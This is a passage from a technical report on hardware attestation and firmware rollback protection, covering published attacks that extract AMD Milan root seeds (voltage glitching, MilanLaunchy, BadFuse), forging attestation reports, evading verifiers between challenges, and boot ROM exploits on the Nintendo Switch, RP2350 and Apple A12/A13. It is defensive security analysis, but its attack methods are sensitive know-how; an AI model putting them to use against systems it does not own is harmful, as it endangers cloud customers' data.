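| Epyc 7272 | Rome (Zen 2) | 17 of 15,459 (0.11%) | 6 of 3,467 (0.17%) |
| Epyc 72F3 | Milan (Zen 3) | 170 of 486,695 (0.035%) | 6 of 4,653 (0.13%) |

An attack that succeeds once in several hundred attempts is practical because a failed attempt takes only about three seconds. The equipment restarts the chip and retries automatically, more than 1,100 times an hour. Buhren and Krachenfels report average waits of 13.5 minutes on Naples and 46.5 minutes on Milan. These averages are rough, since the success rates in the table would give about 27 and 41 minutes, and the researchers warn that successes came unevenly. Finding settings that worked at all took less than six hours on each processor.

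On Naples and Rome, the attack exposed the fixed attestation key. It also defeated Milan's version-bound keys, which are designed so that a key from flawed firmware cannot sign as a newer version. The ROM reads the SVN from the firmware header, which the attackers had written and signed themselves. They set the SVN to 255, the highest possible value, so the ROM gave their firmware the values at the top of the hash chain. From these, they computed the Milan chip's keys for every possible combination of versions.

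The version-bound keys failed because they depended on a version number that only the signature authenticated. Once the ROM accepted the wrong signature, nothing guaranteed that the number was correct. Buhren and Krachenfels recommended deriving the key from a hash of the firmware instead, so that an attacker's firmware would receive a key that AMD had not certified.

An attacker can use a forged attestation report to gain access to a customer's data by persuading the customer to accept a malicious SEV-SNP migration agent. A migration agent is a helper virtual machine that moves a customer's virtual machine between servers and holds the key to its exported memory. The attacker can buy a processor to produce the forged report, so the attack doesn't require physical access to the server that runs the customer's virtual machine.

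The researchers also repeated the 2019 debugging attack on a Rome system with the latest SEV firmware available. Attestation would not have revealed the attack, because the measurement in the attestation report covers the customer's virtual machine, which the attacker had not changed.

AMD acknowledged the findings but made no official statement about them. SEV-SNP's usual threat model excludes attacks that require opening the server. Buhren and Krachenfels assumed an attacker who may have physical access, such as a cloud provider's administrator or maintenance worker. They quote a claim from an AMD paper that even a malicious administrator could not read the data in a protected virtual machine.

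### MilanLaunchy

In 2026 Shen and Qin combined two attacks to obtain the same secret from Milan without disturbing the hardware. MilanLaunchy runs the attacker's code on the security processor, and BadFuse uses that code to recover the root seed.

MilanLaunchy relies on a flaw in Milan's boot ROM that AMD disclosed on 9 November 2021 with almost no technical detail. CIRCL's vulnerability database entry *CVE-2021-26315* (2021) attributes the flaw to an insufficient check of firmware after decryption and rates its severity 7.8 out of 10. Before MilanLaunchy, nobody had shown publicly that an attacker could use it.

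AMD encrypted Milan's early firmware. The code that the chip runs depends on both the encrypted file and the decryption key, so the ROM must check that neither has changed. The ROM checked AMD's signature on the encrypted file, but for the decryption key it relied on a secret that is identical in every Milan chip. Anyone who extracts this secret from one chip can supply a false key to all the others. The file still passes the signature check, but it decrypts into something AMD never wrote. Shen and Qin chose the false key so that the processor went on to run their own code.

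They compared firmware from several generations and found this weakness only in Milan's format.

| Format | What AMD's signature covers | Does a false decryption key go unnoticed? |
|---|---|---|
| Zen 1 | The header and the decrypted firmware | No |
| Zen 3 (Milan) | The header and the encrypted firmware | Yes |
| Zen 4 and Zen 5 | The header and the encrypted firmware, with a hash of the decrypted firmware in the header | No |

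AMD could not repair the ROM in chips it had already sold. According to Shen and Qin, it stopped distributing encrypted firmware and raised the bootloader's SVN in MilanPI 1.0.0.3, a release of the firmware package for Milan. Neither change prevents an owner from reinstalling the old bootloader, because the ROM still accepts encrypted firmware, the old bootloader still has a valid signature, and Milan has no minimum version for the bootloader. The owner can write the old copy to flash memory through the server's remote management controller.

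Milan therefore has the same gap as Naples. The rollback protection that AMD's white paper on SEV-SNP emphasises limits only what old firmware can sign.

This protection works against MilanLaunchy on its own. The vulnerable bootloader has the lowest SVN, so the ROM hashes the root seed down to the lowest version before starting it. The attacker controls the security processor but can't compute the seed for any later bootloader. A verifier that requires the raised bootloader SVN will reject every SEV-SNP report the attacker can sign. On Naples, an attacker in the same position would have had a key that worked for every version.

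MilanLaunchy alone is probably enough to expose customers who still use the older SEV modes on Milan. Those modes rely on the fixed key, which Milan keeps for compatibility. In the Milan firmware that Buhren and Krachenfels analysed, the programs that run after the ROM could access the secret behind this key.

### BadFuse

Milan's ROM copies the root seed from the fuses at startup and then locks those fuses against reading until the next power cycle. Shen and Qin confirmed that the lock works when later attempts to read the seed returned only zeros. However, writing to fuses goes through separate hardware, and they found no working lock there.

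The bootloader's interface for blowing fuses has a legitimate use, which is to let motherboard makers permanently tie a processor to their own firmware. But the same interface also reached the fuses that hold the root seed and those that determine whose signature the chip accepts. Shen and Qin could not determine whether AMD had left out write protection or had built it and left it off by default.

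They describe two independent ways to recover the seed:

- **Replacing the trusted key.** Milan has a set of fuses, which AMD had not disclosed, for the hash of an alternative public key. If they are not empty, the ROM trusts that key instead of AMD's. An attacker can enter their own key, sign firmware with SVN 255, and receive the same values as in the voltage attack.
- **Changing the seed itself.** A fuse can go from 0 to 1 but never back, and blowing a fuse that already holds 1 has no effect. An attacker who blows one of the seed's fuses can therefore see from the chip's attestation key what the fuse held before. If the key changes, it held 0. If the key stays the same, it held 1. In this way the attacker can recover all 256 bits.

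One-way fuses are useful for storing a minimum version because nobody can lower it, but the same property exposes a secret stored in fuses that an attacker can write to. AMD had designed error-correcting data and a checksum for the seed, which could have detected an attacker's changes, but had not turned the checks on.

Changing the seed eventually sets every bit to 1, so the chip itself can no longer sign reports that match AMD's certificates. The attacker can still forge them on an ordinary computer with the recovered seed. Replacing the trusted key instead leaves the seed intact. Both methods permanently alter the chip, but the attacker decides what a forged report contains, so a remote verifier will not detect the changes.

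Shen and Qin ran their experiments on Epyc 7413 processors, a Milan model, with a TYAN motherboard. The server's main operating system still started normally. They report no tests on other models. The flaws probably affect the whole series, though, because all Milan chips share a ROM secret and AMD lists the entire Epyc 7003 series as affected by MilanLaunchy. They have published source code for the complete attack, so a verifier should assume that others can repeat it.

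### AMD's response

Shen and Qin's paper includes a record of their correspondence with AMD.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 6 January | The researchers report MilanLaunchy |
| 30 January | AMD asks them to wait until 12 May, because the attack also affects Threadripper PRO workstation processors |
| 8 April | The researchers report BadFuse |
| 29 April | AMD replies about BadFuse |
| 12 May | AMD publishes bulletin AMD-SB-3045 about MilanLaunchy |

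AMD wrote in its reply about BadFuse that its internal expert "doesn't believe any action is necessary". AMD reasoned that an attacker must first carry out MilanLaunchy, which depends on a vulnerability AMD had already disclosed.

AMD's bulletin *MilanLaunchy Firmware Loader* (2026) describes MilanLaunchy as a "legacy attack" that AMD mitigated in 2021. According to AMD, the attack is not possible on firmware from MilanPI 1.0.0.3 onwards. The bulletin does not mention BadFuse. CIRCL's entry gives 1.0.0.4 as the first unaffected version, but Shen and Qin's analysis of the firmware supports AMD's figure. The difference hardly matters to a remote verifier, who sees SVNs rather than firmware package names.

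AMD's account of MilanLaunchy is accurate for a server that stays on current firmware. It does not apply when the attacker owns the server, because the attacker begins by replacing that firmware. In that case, AMD's only mitigation is version-bound keys and verifiers that check them, which was a reasonable defence before BadFuse.

AMD's reply about BadFuse is harder to accept, because the 2021 mitigation can't be the reason BadFuse needs no action. BadFuse depends on MilanLaunchy, so blocking either attack would break the chain, but nothing blocks MilanLaunchy on a Milan chip. AMD's mitigation only limits what the attacker can sign after MilanLaunchy succeeds, and BadFuse removes that limit.

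Shen and Qin assume an attacker who controls the host's software and can use it to rewrite the flash memory, so AMD also can't dismiss BadFuse as a physical attack, as it could the voltage attack. They argue that this threat model is standard for confidential computing, in which the customer trusts neither the cloud provider's software nor the main processor's firmware.

AMD may have few remedies left for existing chips. If it released firmware that locked the fuses against writing, a hostile owner would simply load an older bootloader that does not. Most of Shen and Qin's recommendations are for future designs:

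- remove the option of an alternative public key
- make the attestation key depend on which public key the chip trusts
- add write protection for the seed's fuses
- turn on the seed's error checks

They also suggest deriving keys from a hash of the firmware, as Buhren and Krachenfels had suggested earlier. This would help if an attacker replaced the trusted key, but not if the attacker recovered the seed directly from the processor's fuses.

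Shen and Qin's map of Milan's fuses includes bits for revoking public keys. AMD might therefore be able to revoke the key that signed the old bootloader, as it suggested for Naples, and re-sign the current firmware with another key. That would protect servers with honest owners against later intruders. It would do nothing about seeds that someone had already extracted, and a hostile owner could refuse the update. Even without a technical remedy, AMD could tell customers that a Milan report no longer proves the firmware version.

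### What a Milan report now proves

Even if an SEV-SNP report from a Milan chip has a valid signature, the verifier's latest nonce and up-to-date SVNs, what it proves depends on what people have done to the chip since AMD made it.

| History of the chip | What the report shows |
|---|---|
| Nobody has attacked it | The chip is running firmware at least as new as the report states |
| Someone has used MilanLaunchy but never obtained the root seed | The same, because the old bootloader could not have signed this report |
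| Someone has extracted the root seed by voltage attack or BadFuse | Nothing about the firmware, and the report may not have come from the chip at all |

The verifier cannot tell from the report which row applies. Requiring a higher minimum version does not help, because a forger with the root seed can sign for any version, including ones AMD has not released. Requiring a fresh nonce does not help either. Accepting only the keys that AMD issues to cloud providers also fails, because the chip's version-bound key protects those keys on their way to the chip.

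Shen and Qin's central claim, that an attacker can forge a Milan report for any firmware version, therefore holds. The signature on a Milan report no longer proves that the report is genuine if the attacker could be the chip's owner or anyone else who has controlled its flash memory. This includes previous owners, because a seed they extracted years ago remains valid.

Milan attestation can still help an operator who trusts its own staff find servers that missed an update. A verifier can also limit forgery by keeping a list of the chips it expects reports from. AMD issues each certificate for a particular chip, so an attacker who has extracted the seed of one spare processor cannot pose as a different processor on the list.

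A list of chips does not stop an owner who attacks the listed chips. The 2021 voltage attack requires someone to open each server and solder wires to its motherboard. BadFuse, the 2026 attack, needs only software, so an owner with thousands of Milan servers could automate it.

### Which findings extend to other processors

The evidence is much thinner for the generations after Milan.

| Series | Attestation key for the newest SEV mode | Voltage attack of 2021 | MilanLaunchy | BadFuse |
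|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naples (Zen 1) | Fixed | Worked | Format not vulnerable | Not tested |
| Rome (Zen 2) | Fixed | Worked | Not tested | Not tested |
| Milan (Zen 3) | Version-bound | Worked | Worked | Worked |
| Genoa (Zen 4) and Turin (Zen 5) | Version-bound | Not tested | Format not vulnerable | Not tested |

Shen and Qin ruled out the decryption flaw on Zen 4 and Zen 5 by examining the firmware format, but they did not report whether the fuses on those chips have write protection. To try BadFuse on them, an attacker would first need another way to run code on the security processor. Someone with physical access may have such a way, since AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* (2026), which responds to a separate report from Shen, lists Genoa and Turin as well as Milan. AMD has released fixes for that problem. Nobody has publicly shown that the root seed of a Genoa or Turin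 chip can be extracted, but the published work does not rule this out.

Shen and Qin report that Threadripper PRO 5000 workstation processors have the same vulnerable ROM as Milan and no version-bound keys. For these processors, they worry mainly about an attacker who tampers with a machine before it reaches the buyer. MilanLaunchy can bypass the lock that ties a processor to its motherboard maker's firmware, and the computer still starts normally. AMD has no firmware fix for these processors and recommends using any platform controls that prevent changes to the flash memory. A buyer who suspects tampering can also overwrite the flash with an official image.

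In a February bulletin, AMD (2026) listed another flaw in its protection against downgrades, CVE-2025-52536. SEV firmware failed to protect a lock bit from changes, so an attacker with high privileges on the server could downgrade firmware. AMD rated the flaw's severity at 6.7 out of 10.

Attestation can also fail when the firmware is current and the root seed is safe. *Mior* (2026), from the XCA research project, describes a software-only attack on the connections inside the chip. While the security processor is setting up the table that records which virtual machine owns each page of memory, the attacker redirects its reads and writes to a device the attacker controls. The security processor's checks pass, but the real table remains uninitialised. The cloud provider's software can then read and change a customer's memory or forge valid attestation reports. A minimum firmware version can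 stop this attack only after AMD has a fix and the verifier requires it.

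## Checking a chip's firmware version from outside

A verifier enforces a minimum firmware version by reading the version from a remote chip's attestation report, so the check works only if the report is genuine. The chip's owner can defeat it by extracting the chip's root seed, as BadFuse allows on Milan, or by misrouting the security processor's memory traffic to forge reports, as Schlüter, Wech and Shinde showed in *FABRICKED*.

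### From challenge to decision

Intel leaves each verifier to decide which checks to make. For an AMD server, a careful verifier would take six steps.

1. Send a nonce. A virtual machine on the server passes it to the chip, which copies it into the report before signing.
2. Obtain the certificate for that chip and TCB version, follow it back to AMD, and consult a current revocation list.
3. Check the report's signature and nonce.
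4. Split the TCB version into the SVNs of the separate components.
5. Compare each SVN with the minimum for that component.
6. Accept the server, accept it with a warning or limited access, or refuse it.

According to AMD's *SEV Secure Nested Paging Firmware ABI Specification* (2025), the cloud provider's software can also request a report on a customer's virtual machine. The chip then fills the nonce field with zeros and marks the report as requested by the host. Without a nonce from the verifier, such a report could be months old, so a verifier that needs fresh evidence should reject it.

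The provider can also make the chip leave its reports unsigned or replace the chip identifier in them with zeros. A verifier cannot authenticate an unsigned report. A missing identifier matters most when the signing key is the provider's VLEK, which does not identify a single chip, because the verifier then cannot tell whether the reports came from one server or many.

A verifier that uses an old revocation list can accept a certificate that has since been revoked. In 2025 the TEE.fail researchers built a bot that produced fake reports with a genuine SGX attestation key. Intel updated its revocation lists in response, but warned that the sample verification tool supplied with the bot would keep accepting the fake reports because it used a stored copy of the old list.

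A programmer might also compare SVNs incorrectly. AMD packs them into one 64-bit number, with a byte for each component, and the programmer might compare that whole number with a minimum. If the verifier requires at least SVN 5 for every component, a chip with one component at SVN 4 can still pass, because a component in a more significant byte is at SVN 6.

| | Microcode | SEV firmware | Security processor's operating system | Bootloader |
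|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verifier's minimum | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Server's report | 6 | 4 | 5 | 4 |

On Milan, the microcode's SVN occupies the highest byte, so the server's packed number is larger than the minimum and the server passes with two outdated components. *CoRIM-SEV* (2024), a draft format for AMD's reference values, warns that this kind of ordering is vulnerable to downgrade attacks. The verifier has to compare the bytes one by one.

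The verifier also needs to know the processor model. Turin arranges the bytes differently, so a verifier that used Milan's layout would mistake another component's SVN for the bootloader's. Microcode numbers differ even within a series. AMD's *SEV-SNP Guest Stack Pointer Corruption Vulnerability* gives a minimum of 222 for standard Milan processors and 71 for the Milan-X variant. Requiring 222 for both would reject fully patched Milan-X servers, and requiring 71 for both would accept standard Milan servers that still had the flaw. Current reports include the processor's family, model and stepping (its hardware revision), which the verifier can use to choose the right minimum.

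### Four versions in one AMD report

Cloud providers want to update SEV firmware without stopping customers' virtual machines, according to KVM Forum's *Supporting SEV firmware hotload in KVM* (2025). AMD supports this and lets the operator try new firmware before committing to it, so an attestation report contains four TCB versions.

| Field | What it records |
|---|---|
| Current | The firmware loaded now |
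| Committed | The version below which the operator can no longer return by a live update |
| Reported | The version whose key signs the report, which the operator can set to any value up to the committed one |
| Launch | The firmware that was current when the virtual machine started or arrived from another server |

The next table follows the SVN of the SEV firmware through a live update, with one virtual machine running throughout.

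| Event | Current | Committed | Reported | Launch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The server boots SVN 4 and a customer starts a virtual machine | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| The operator loads SVN 5 provisionally | 5 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| The operator commits SVN 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 4 |
| The operator sets the reported version back to 4 | 5 | 5 | 4 | 4 |

AMD lets operators hold back the reported version so that customers have time to fetch the certificate for the new key before the chip starts using it. But the reported version is the most important field for a verifier to check. An owner who has stolen the key for SVN 4 can write 5 into the current and committed fields of a forged report, but can only sign it with the SVN 4 key. A verifier that checked only the current version would accept the forgery.

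The committed version matters because the operator can return to the earlier firmware without a restart until they commit the new one. Andersen (2026), in *[RFC v1 6/6] crypto/ccp*, proposed Linux support that always loads new firmware provisionally and waits for the operator to commit it. A hostile owner could keep SVN 4 as the committed version, load SVN 5 to answer a challenge, and then return to SVN 4. The report would show 5 as the current version but 4 as the committed and reported versions, because provisional firmware never signs with a key newer than the committed version.

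Checking the launch version guards against tampering that happened before an update. If a customer's virtual machine started under SVN 4, the chip's owner may have used the flaw to tamper with it, and updating to SVN 5 does not undo the tampering. If this is a concern, the verifier should require a launch version of at least 5. The customer can meet this requirement by starting a new virtual machine after the update.

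### Whether a commitment survives a restart

The Linux kernel's *The Definitive SEV Guest API Documentation* describes committing as a way to prevent rollback. According to AMD's specification, the commit command updates the committed TCB version, the committed release number and the reported TCB version. If the reported version changes, the chip also deletes any provider key it has loaded. None of the listed actions writes to fuses or flash memory, so the specification gives little support for interpreting the kernel documentation to mean that committing works like blowing a fuse.

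In AMD's example, a server boots release 1.51.1 from flash, and 1.51.1 is the committed release. The operator then loads 1.51.21 and commits it. The example doesn't include a restart, and AMD describes no step that would store the commitment or write the new release to flash. After a power cycle, the server would most likely boot 1.51.1 again and treat it as the committed release.

This is an inference from the specification, not a test on hardware, but it fits Shen and Qin's finding that Milan has no minimum version for its bootloader. Until AMD documents permanent storage for the committed version, a verifier should assume that the owner can undo a commitment by restarting with older firmware in flash. The next genuine report would show the lower version, but the commitment would not stop the old firmware from running.

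### Intel's TCB recoveries

Intel responds to a flaw in SGX or TDX with what it calls a TCB recovery, issuing new certificates and signed reference data. A verifier compares the SVNs in a report with the reference data to get a status label. Intel's *Platform TCB* defines six labels and leaves the verifier to decide how to respond to each, so the responses below are only suggestions for a case where the owner may be hostile.

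| Label | State of the machine | Suggested response |
|---|---|---|
| UpToDate | It has the latest patches and no known advisory applies | Accept |
| SWHardeningNeeded | It has the latest patches, but the protected program also has to change | Accept only programs known to include the change |
| ConfigurationNeeded | It has the latest patches, but a hardware setting has to change | Refuse until the setting changes |
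| ConfigurationAndSWHardeningNeeded | It needs both changes | Refuse until both are in place |
| OutOfDate | It lacks patches from the latest recovery | Refuse, or allow access only to the update |
| OutOfDateConfigurationNeeded | It lacks patches and needs a different hardware setting | Refuse, or allow access only to the update |

The reference data a verifier downloads determines which recovery counts as the latest. According to Intel's *Platform Security Guidance*, Intel offers each set as "early" data when it discloses the flaws and as "standard" data 12 months later.

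| Recovery | Early data | Standard data |
|---|---|---|
| 19 | 13 May 2025 | 13 May 2026 |
| 20 | 12 August 2025 | 12 August 2026 |
| 21 (TDX only) | 10 February 2026 | 10 February 2027 |

A verifier that doesn't specify which data it wants gets the standard data, as a forum moderator at Intel explained (Scott_R_Intel, in *Intel® Provisioning Certification Service (PCS) Changes*). On 1 December 2026, the standard data was from recovery 20. A TDX server without the fixes from February could therefore still receive the label UpToDate, almost ten months after Intel disclosed the flaws.

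The verifier can avoid this by requesting the early data. It can also request a recovery by number, which helps when Intel announces two within a year, because the early data would then require the newer one and the standard data would not yet require either.

Intel justifies grace periods on the grounds that if every unpatched machine became "out of date" at once, a service might have to turn away a large part of its users. Cloud providers also need time to update all their servers, and a customer may have to change its own software.

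Intel describes other ways to lengthen the grace period, such as downloading the old reference data the day before the new data appear and keeping the old data in a local cache until they expire. Intel considers this practical only for cloud providers, enterprises and others that run their own platforms. But if the verifier relies on a cache that the chip's owner controls, the owner decides how long old firmware remains acceptable.

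One sample policy accepts an outdated machine for seven months. The seven months run from the date of the machine's existing TCB level, not the date of the missing fix. If that level dates from 12 August 2025, the machine passes until 12 March 2026, only 30 days after recovery 21. A machine that missed two recoveries in quick succession would get no extra time. The policy is therefore stricter than it sounds, but it still gives a hostile owner a month to use flaws that Intel has just disclosed.

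Intel eventually ends support for a processor and stops looking for flaws in it or issuing fixes. It therefore gives the processor no positive label from the first recovery after support ends.

### Pressure to accept outdated machines

A strict policy can drive away a company's customers. *SoK: SGX.Fail: How Stuff Gets eXposed*, by van Schaik, Seto and colleagues, looks at how this affects software that depends on SGX. One example on the project's website is PowerDVD, a program that plays ultra-high-definition Blu-ray discs and uses SGX to prevent copying. Requiring SGX already limited the program to a small range of computers, and many of their owners would find a BIOS update difficult. CyberLink, which makes PowerDVD, had to choose between playing discs on outdated, untrusted machines and restricting the program to the few that were up to date.

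The likely attacker is the computer's owner, since the protection exists to stop viewers from copying discs. Someone who wants to copy a film has a reason to keep old firmware, and the company cannot easily distinguish that person from a customer who has never updated a BIOS. If the company makes an exception for such customers, people who want to copy films can use it too.

Some products allow narrower exceptions. SCONE, which protects programs with SGX, rejects a machine by default if security advisories affect its firmware. A user who considers an advisory irrelevant, or is waiting for a fix, can accept an outdated TCB but must name the advisories to ignore. If a new advisory affects the machine, SCONE rejects it again until someone has considered that advisory.

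This works only if the list of advisories is complete. Intel found that its verification library could omit advisories about the TDX module, a fault first identified with recovery 18. It fixed the library in late 2025. The status labels and dates were correct throughout, so a verifier that also checked them would still have noticed an outdated machine.

### When the version number misleads

An attestation report can contain the correct security version number (SVN) and still leave the verifier unsure whether a fix is in place. AMD's bulletin AMD-SB-3033, published on 11 August 2026, concerns a way for someone with physical access to run code on the security processor. AMD had released the Milan fix in December 2025, in firmware package MilanPI 1.0.0.J, but according to a footnote, this package left the bootloader's SVN unchanged.

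A verifier therefore cannot use the bootloader's SVN to tell whether a Milan server has the package. The version-bound key does not help either, because the bootloader contributes the same number to it before and after the update. AMD lists no other SVN to check. Instead, the bulletin points to bit 5 of the report's platform information.

AMD's January 2025 specification defines that bit as the result of a check for memory aliases, which are different addresses that lead to the same place in memory. An attacker can use aliases to bypass restrictions on who may read or change a page. The bit is set if the chip has completed the check since its last reset and found no aliases. But this definition is 11 months older than the Milan fix, and the bulletin does not explain how the two are related. Earlier firmware may set the bit too, so the bit alone does not prove that the server has the December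 package.

A server can have a security fix without being able to prove it, as AMD's bulletin AMD-SB-3019 from February 2025 shows. Google researchers had found that Epyc processors did not properly verify signatures on microcode, so an administrator could load malicious microcode and break the protection of a customer's virtual machine. New microcode fixed the flaw, but AMD also had to update the SEV firmware on some platforms before they could attest to the fix. The operator had to install a new BIOS and restart the server.

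For this flaw, AMD's table lists a SEV firmware SVN of 24 on Milan and 23 on Genoa. Verifiers thus have to check the SEV firmware's SVN to learn whether the microcode has been fixed. The microcode's own number would be weaker evidence, since malicious microcode might report a false one.

Intel's reports can lag in a similar way. Some microcode fixes appear in attestation only after the operator installs a BIOS that contains them. Others don't need a new BIOS, but the operator has to close every SGX enclave, run an instruction that updates the SVN, and start the enclaves again. If the operating system doesn't support that instruction, the machine needs a restart.

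Reference data can be wrong as well. In 2025, Intel's early data for recovery 19 listed a BIOS update as required for some machines that needed only a microcode update through the operating system. Scott_R_Intel, the moderator who announced the correction in *Trusted Computing Base Recovery 19 Update*, called this "over-enforcing". An honest operator who had already fixed the flaw could have failed the check, which is a reason to investigate an unexpected failure before accusing anyone of a downgrade.

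AMD is adding a more direct way to check for fixes. Sampat, in *[PATCH v5] crypto/ccp*, submitted Linux support in June 2026 for a command that lists which fixes the SEV firmware supports and which it has verified. According to the Linux kernel documentation (2026), each fix has its own bit, which AMD explains in its security bulletins. The list would distinguish two servers with the same SVN if only one had the fix. The Linux interface gives the list to the server's administrator, though, and a remote verifier can rely on it only if the chip also includes it in a signed report.

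### What happens between two reports

Even an accurate report describes the chip only at the time of signing. Suppose the verifier sends a challenge every hour, on the hour, and the server takes ten minutes to restart.

| Time | What the owner does |
|---|---|
| 12:00 | Answers the challenge with SVN 5, then starts to reboot into SVN 4 |
| 12:10 | Begins running SVN 4 |
| 12:50 | Starts to reboot into SVN 5 |
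| 13:00 | Answers the next challenge with SVN 5 |

Both reports are genuine and fresh, yet the old, flawed firmware ran for 40 of the 60 minutes between them. If challenges are T minutes apart and a restart takes r minutes, it can run for T − 2r minutes between challenges, and the owner loses the other 2r minutes to restarts.

| Time between challenges | Longest run of old firmware | Share of the time |
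|---|---|---|
| 24 hours | 23 hours 40 minutes | 99% |
| 1 hour | 40 minutes | 67% |
| 30 minutes | 10 minutes | 33% |
| 20 minutes | None | 0% |

More frequent challenges shrink the gap, but a server that restarts faster needs them more often. Unpredictable challenges are harder to evade. If they arrive at random, once an hour on average, the owner in the example needs a full hour without one, including both restarts. The chance of that is about 37%, and the chance of succeeding ten times in a row is roughly 1 in 22,000.

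A challenge works only if the verifier sets a deadline shorter than a restart and treats silence as a failure. With a deadline of 15 minutes, the owner could run SVN 4 until a challenge arrives, then reboot into SVN 5 and still answer in time. Honest servers that happen to be restarting would also miss a short deadline, so operators would need a way to announce maintenance. The verifier also has to choose which chips to challenge, which matters most when an agreement covers too many chips to check them all.

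The verifier could also look for signs of a restart. AMD's chips give each virtual machine a report identifier that stays the same until the machine ends or moves to another server. The identifier is meant to identify virtual machines, but a verifier could keep its own virtual machine running on the server and compare the identifiers in successive reports. A restart would normally end that virtual machine, and its replacement would have a different identifier.

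If the identifier stayed the same and the first report already showed SVN 5 as committed, the owner could not have gone back to SVN 4 between reports, because that would have required a restart, which would have changed the identifier. A new identifier would mean that the verifier could not account for the server for some period, but it would not reveal which firmware had run during that time. Planned maintenance would also produce a new identifier.

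Fuses prevent downgrades between challenges rather than revealing them. Once a chip's fuses hold a minimum of 5, the owner cannot boot SVN 4, however rarely the verifier sends a challenge. A signed report that includes the fuse value therefore lets the verifier rule out firmware below that minimum on every later boot, provided that the chip enforces the minimum and its fuses and keys remain secure. A report that gives only the running version covers a single moment. Caliptra's certificates include the fuse value for its own firmware, but AMD's January 2025 report format has no field for one, so a verifier of AMD servers has to keep sending challenges.

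## Boot ROM flaws and physical attacks by the chip's holder

An anti-rollback fuse blocks old firmware only if the chip reads the fuse correctly and acts on the result. An owner with access to the machine can attack either step to run old firmware even though the fuse remains blown.

### The bit, the reading and the comparison

If a chip's fuses hold a minimum SVN of 5, an owner who wants to boot firmware with an SVN of 4 can try to change the stored bits, make the chip misread them, or interfere with the comparison between the minimum and the firmware's SVN.

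Changing the fuse bits is the hardest attack. MITRE notes that an attacker with full physical access and expensive, specialised equipment might be able to "unblow" a fuse. HackerNoon wrote in 2018 that replacing the fuses inside a games console's processor was theoretically possible, but too invasive and expensive to be practical. Neither source describes anyone changing fuses in either way.

Much of the public evidence on the other two targets comes from the RP2350, a microcontroller that Raspberry Pi released in August 2024. The company offered a prize for extracting a secret from the chip's antifuses and received four valid entries, all of which required physical access. It describes them in *Security through transparency*.

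One winner, Aedan Cullen, made the chip misread its antifuses. To detect power faults, the chip reads a known test value alongside its security settings. When Cullen cut the antifuses' power during startup, they kept returning the test value. The test passed, but the chip also read that value as its security settings, which turned debugging on. The antifuses had not changed. Keysight's *Security Highlight* (2025) puts the cost of the equipment at well under $1,000.

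If an owner could make a chip misread its version fuses as 0 in this way, the chip would enforce no minimum firmware version until the next restart. Storing each bit in three fuses protects against one bad fuse, but not against a fault that replaces the whole reading.

In *Laser Fault Injection on a Budget*, Kévin Courdesses (writing as courk, 2025) instead attacked the decision to run the firmware. A single pulse from a home-built laser made the chip check a validly signed file and then run an unsigned one. An attacker who defeats the signature check can run firmware with any SVN, as the voltage attack on AMD's Epyc processors showed. A downgrade requires less because the old firmware's signature is genuine, so the attacker only has to disrupt the comparison of version numbers.

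An attacker may also want to read the stored bits. According to Raspberry Pi, a team from the security company IOActive used a focused ion beam to make the RP2350's antifuses visible. So far, the method shows only whether at least one of two neighbouring bits is set. Exposing a minimum version is harmless because it isn't secret, but a root seed in the same kind of memory could be at risk.

### The Nintendo Switch

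An owner of a Nintendo Switch games console can bypass its fuse counter by taking control before anything checks the count. Each version of the system software has an expected number of blown fuses. *Fuses*, a page on the technical wiki Switchbrew, lists these numbers up to version 18.1.0, and FuseCheck, a program that checks the count, includes later ones.

| System version | Blown fuses expected |
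|---|---|
| 1.0.0 | 1 |
| 4.0.0 to 4.1.0 | 5 |
| 7.0.0 to 8.0.1 | 9 |
| 17.0.0 to 18.1.0 | 19 |
| 21.0.0 to 21.0.1 | 22 |

The boot ROM starts the first bootloader, which makes the comparison. A console with nine blown fuses can run any version from 7.0.0 to 8.0.1. If the owner installs version 4.1.0, its bootloader finds more blown fuses than that version allows and stops. If the owner installs version 17.0.0, its bootloader blows ten more fuses and restarts the console. HackerNoon counts 32 fuses in the set, which would leave ten unused after version 21.0.1.

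The expected number comes with the system software, so an old version has to start before its own check can reject it. NVIDIA's DRIVE computers have the same weakness in the firmware of some internal processors.

In 2018, hackers published a flaw in the boot ROM of the Switch's processor, NVIDIA's Tegra X1. In USB recovery mode, the ROM did not properly limit how much data it copied, so a connected device could take control before the first bootloader started. The owner could then load an old system version without running the code that counts the fuses.

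fail0verflow's *ShofEL2, a Tegra X1 and Nintendo Switch exploit* explains what else the flaw gave an attacker. It exposed all the console's cryptographic keys and the boot ROM's own code. The owner has to repeat the attack over USB at every start, but it does not need to touch the on-board storage. HackerNoon estimated that about 15 million consoles were vulnerable.

Nintendo could fix the flaw only during manufacture, so consoles already sold stayed vulnerable. The processor can load small corrections to its boot ROM from fuses, and according to Switchbrew, a later batch of the original model has a correction that limits the size of the USB request.

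A similar flaw in an attesting chip could defeat version-bound keys as well as fuses, because an attacker who takes over the boot ROM early enough may be able to copy the root seed before the ROM locks or erases it.

### usbliter8 on Apple's A12 and A13

A newer boot ROM flaw affects Apple's A12 and A13 chips, used in iPhones. The security company Paradigm Shift published it, with working code, in *Introducing usbliter8* on 18 June 2026.

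The flaw combines two faults. The chips' USB controller stores incoming requests in a small area of memory and, when the area is full, moves back a fixed distance to return to the start. If the requests were shorter than usual, it can move back too far and overwrite memory that belongs to other code. A separate unit could have confined the controller to its own memory, but the boot ROM left this protection off.

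The older A11 is not vulnerable, because its software resets the controller's position after every request. The protection appears to be on in the A14 and later chips, so the same attack does not work on them.

An attacker needs the device itself, a USB connection and a small RP2350 microcontroller board. According to The Hacker News' *Unpatchable 'usbliter8' Exploit Breaks Apple A12 and A13 SecureROM Boot Chain*, the attack takes less than two seconds. Afterwards, the attacker can start any copy of iBoot, the next bootloader in Apple's boot chain, without a signature check. CyberInsider says the attacker can also lower the chip's production security mode, and that the changes last only for the current recovery session.

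The attack does not work over a network. It also does not directly compromise the Secure Enclave, the separate processor that protects keys on Apple's devices (Mascellino, 2026, *Unpatchable BootROM Flaw Impacts Apple A12, A13 Chips*). However, Paradigm Shift warns that control of the boot ROM can make wider attacks possible.

Paradigm Shift did not present usbliter8 as a downgrade attack, but an attacker who can start iBoot without a signature can presumably start an old copy too. Apple's server cannot prevent this by refusing to authorise that version, because the refusal matters only if the device checks for it. Keeping the keys in a separate processor limits the damage, because an attacker who can run old software does not automatically get the keys, whereas on the Switch one flaw exposed both.

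### Ledger Donjon's laser attack on the RP2350

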